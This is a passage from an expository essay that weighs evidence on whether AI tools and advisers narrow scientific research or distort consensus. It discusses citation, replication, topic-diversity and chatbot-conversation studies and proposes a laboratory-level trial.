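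The numbers have other possible explanations. The critical papers may have been less visible or less convincing for good reasons, and citing authors may have considered them and set them aside. Greenberg, who works on this disease, judged which papers supported the claim, and another reader might have classified some of them differently. He also chose a claim he already considered weak, and without a similar map of a well-founded claim, we cannot tell how lopsided citations normally are. Citations also show only what people write in papers, which may differ from what they believe.

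An AI adviser that learned from this literature, or searched it, would find the claim often stated as fact and rarely contradicted. If it judged the claim by counting these statements, it would repeat the error more confidently than any single paper does. Tracing each statement back to its data would instead lead it to a handful of experiments, mostly from one place. No benchmark discussed here tests which method AI systems use.

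### Centralised communities and replication

Greenberg's study follows one claim closely. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (2019), Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans examined 51,292 published claims from 3,363 papers about how a drug or other chemical affects a gene, for example by making it less active. They checked each claim against the results of a large programme that had measured such effects in many kinds of cell by one standard automated method. They counted a claim as replicated if the programme found an effect in the same direction.

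Claims from a single paper replicated 19% more often than chance, and claims from several papers replicated 45.5% more often. If half of all claims would replicate by chance, the replication rates would be about 60% and 73%. Agreement among papers is therefore informative on average, though the 45.5% estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from 22% to 74%.

Danchev and colleagues then examined when such agreement is more reliable, using the 2,493 claims backed by at least two published findings. Claims that separate teams had reached by different methods replicated more often than claims from centralised communities, in which the same authors appeared on many of the papers and the laboratories used similar methods.

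We would expect this result from Goldman's argument about gurus, since papers that share a flawed method can all be wrong in the same way. The result is not evidence for the Zollman effect, because the data show who wrote papers together and which methods they used, while Zollman's networks describe who sees whose results. Many independent teams could still read all of one another's work as soon as it appears.

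Cause and effect could also run the other way. A strong effect that appears in every kind of cell will attract independent teams, who will find it with whatever methods they have. An effect that exists only in one tissue may stay with the few specialists who know how to study it. Their claim could be correct and still fail to match the results of a programme that used other cells. Danchev and colleagues compared existing communities, without random assignment of claims to centralised or decentralised groups.

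If the explanation in terms of shared methods is right, agreement among fifty laboratories that let the same AI agent choose their methods might be no stronger evidence than agreement within one centralised group. A count of authors would not reveal this, because laboratories with no authors in common would look decentralised.

### AI use and the range of topics

The largest study so far of AI's effect on science is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu, Li and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). The researchers trained a language model to recognise natural science papers that had used AI, and applied it to 41.3 million papers. They represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space, with papers on similar subjects close together, and measured a group's range of topics by how much of the space its papers covered.

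| Comparison of research that uses AI with research that does not | Difference |
|---|---|
| Papers published per scientist | 3.02 times as many |
| Citations received per scientist | 4.84 times as many |
| Time taken to become a project leader | 1.37 years less |
| Range of topics covered | 4.63% smaller |
| Engagement among scientists in follow-on work | 22% lower |

Scientists who used AI did well individually, but their combined work covered a slightly narrower range of subjects. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws scientists towards subjects that already have plenty of data. In Fazelpour and colleagues' simulations, individuals also gain while the community loses diversity, but the two studies measure diversity too differently to compare the size of the loss.

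Much of the difference between scientists who use AI and those who don't could come from who adopts it. People in large, well-funded laboratories may publish more and have easier access to the tools. Selection could also explain the narrower range of topics. Most AI methods need a lot of data, so papers that use them will cluster where data are plentiful even if nobody has changed subject. The whole field could still cover every topic it did before, even if AI papers cover a narrower range, as long as other scientists carry on as before. To show that AI caused a contraction, a study would need to follow the same fields or scientists before and after they adopted it, and compare them with similar ones that had not.

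The papers cover several eras of AI, and in most of those eras AI meant a tool for analysing data, such as a program that classifies images. Such a tool does not praise its user's hypothesis or tell her which theory to believe. The narrowing that Hao and colleagues found may therefore have little to do with advice from AI. It could grow or shrink now that researchers also ask AI systems what to work on.

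### Diversity in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of their feedback loop in real chatbot conversations. They used WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, which people had agreed to share in return for free access to OpenAI's GPT models. They extracted concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches. Their measure of diversity was higher when the concepts people raised were farther apart on the tree.

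During this period OpenAI replaced the models behind the service several times. If models learn from their users and then influence them, each new version might narrow what people talk about. Qiu and colleagues therefore compared the trend in diversity just before and just after each change. After some releases diversity dropped suddenly and stayed lower, as they had predicted, but in other comparisons it rose.

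The rises make the result hard to interpret. Neither drops nor rises give the lock-in hypothesis much support if its defenders can explain the rises by saying that some versions happened to be trained on more varied material. With only a few release dates, a couple of drops could also be coincidence.

A change in who was using the service could also have caused the fall in diversity. A new version may attract programmers who all want help with similar code, which would make conversations less varied on average even if no one's interests had narrowed. Qiu and colleagues could rule this out more convincingly by following the same people across a release, if enough of them kept using the service. Even then, a fall in diversity would not prove consensus, let alone a false one, because two users can discuss the same narrow topic and hold opposite beliefs about it. WildChat's users are also members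 of the public, and few of them ask about their own research.

### Whether AI advice has moved a field's consensus

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study showing that AI advice changed what a scientific field believes. The records needed for such a study are scattered. AI companies have the conversations but usually don't know what a researcher believed beforehand or which experiment she ran afterwards, and researchers seldom report in their papers which ideas came from an AI. For the same reason, nobody has measured the trust values that determine whether the community in Qiu and colleagues' model locks in, or how often researchers in the same field receive the same advice.

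Even with a complete record, a rise in agreement after researchers began to use AI would not show that anything had gone wrong, because fields also converge when the evidence is good. An investigator would need questions whose answers later became known from an independent source, as when a trial that counted deaths showed that the heart drugs were killing patients. Such answers can take decades, and researchers have had useful AI advisers for only a few years.

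There are too few comparable scientific fields to run a randomised trial on whole fields, but individual laboratories are more numerous. A funder could give some laboratories an AI adviser that always reports the strongest evidence against the researcher's view, give others an ordinary one, and record which theories each laboratory then tested. This would not measure the field's eventual consensus, but it would show whether advice changes who keeps testing the unpopular theory, which determines the outcome in Zollman's model.
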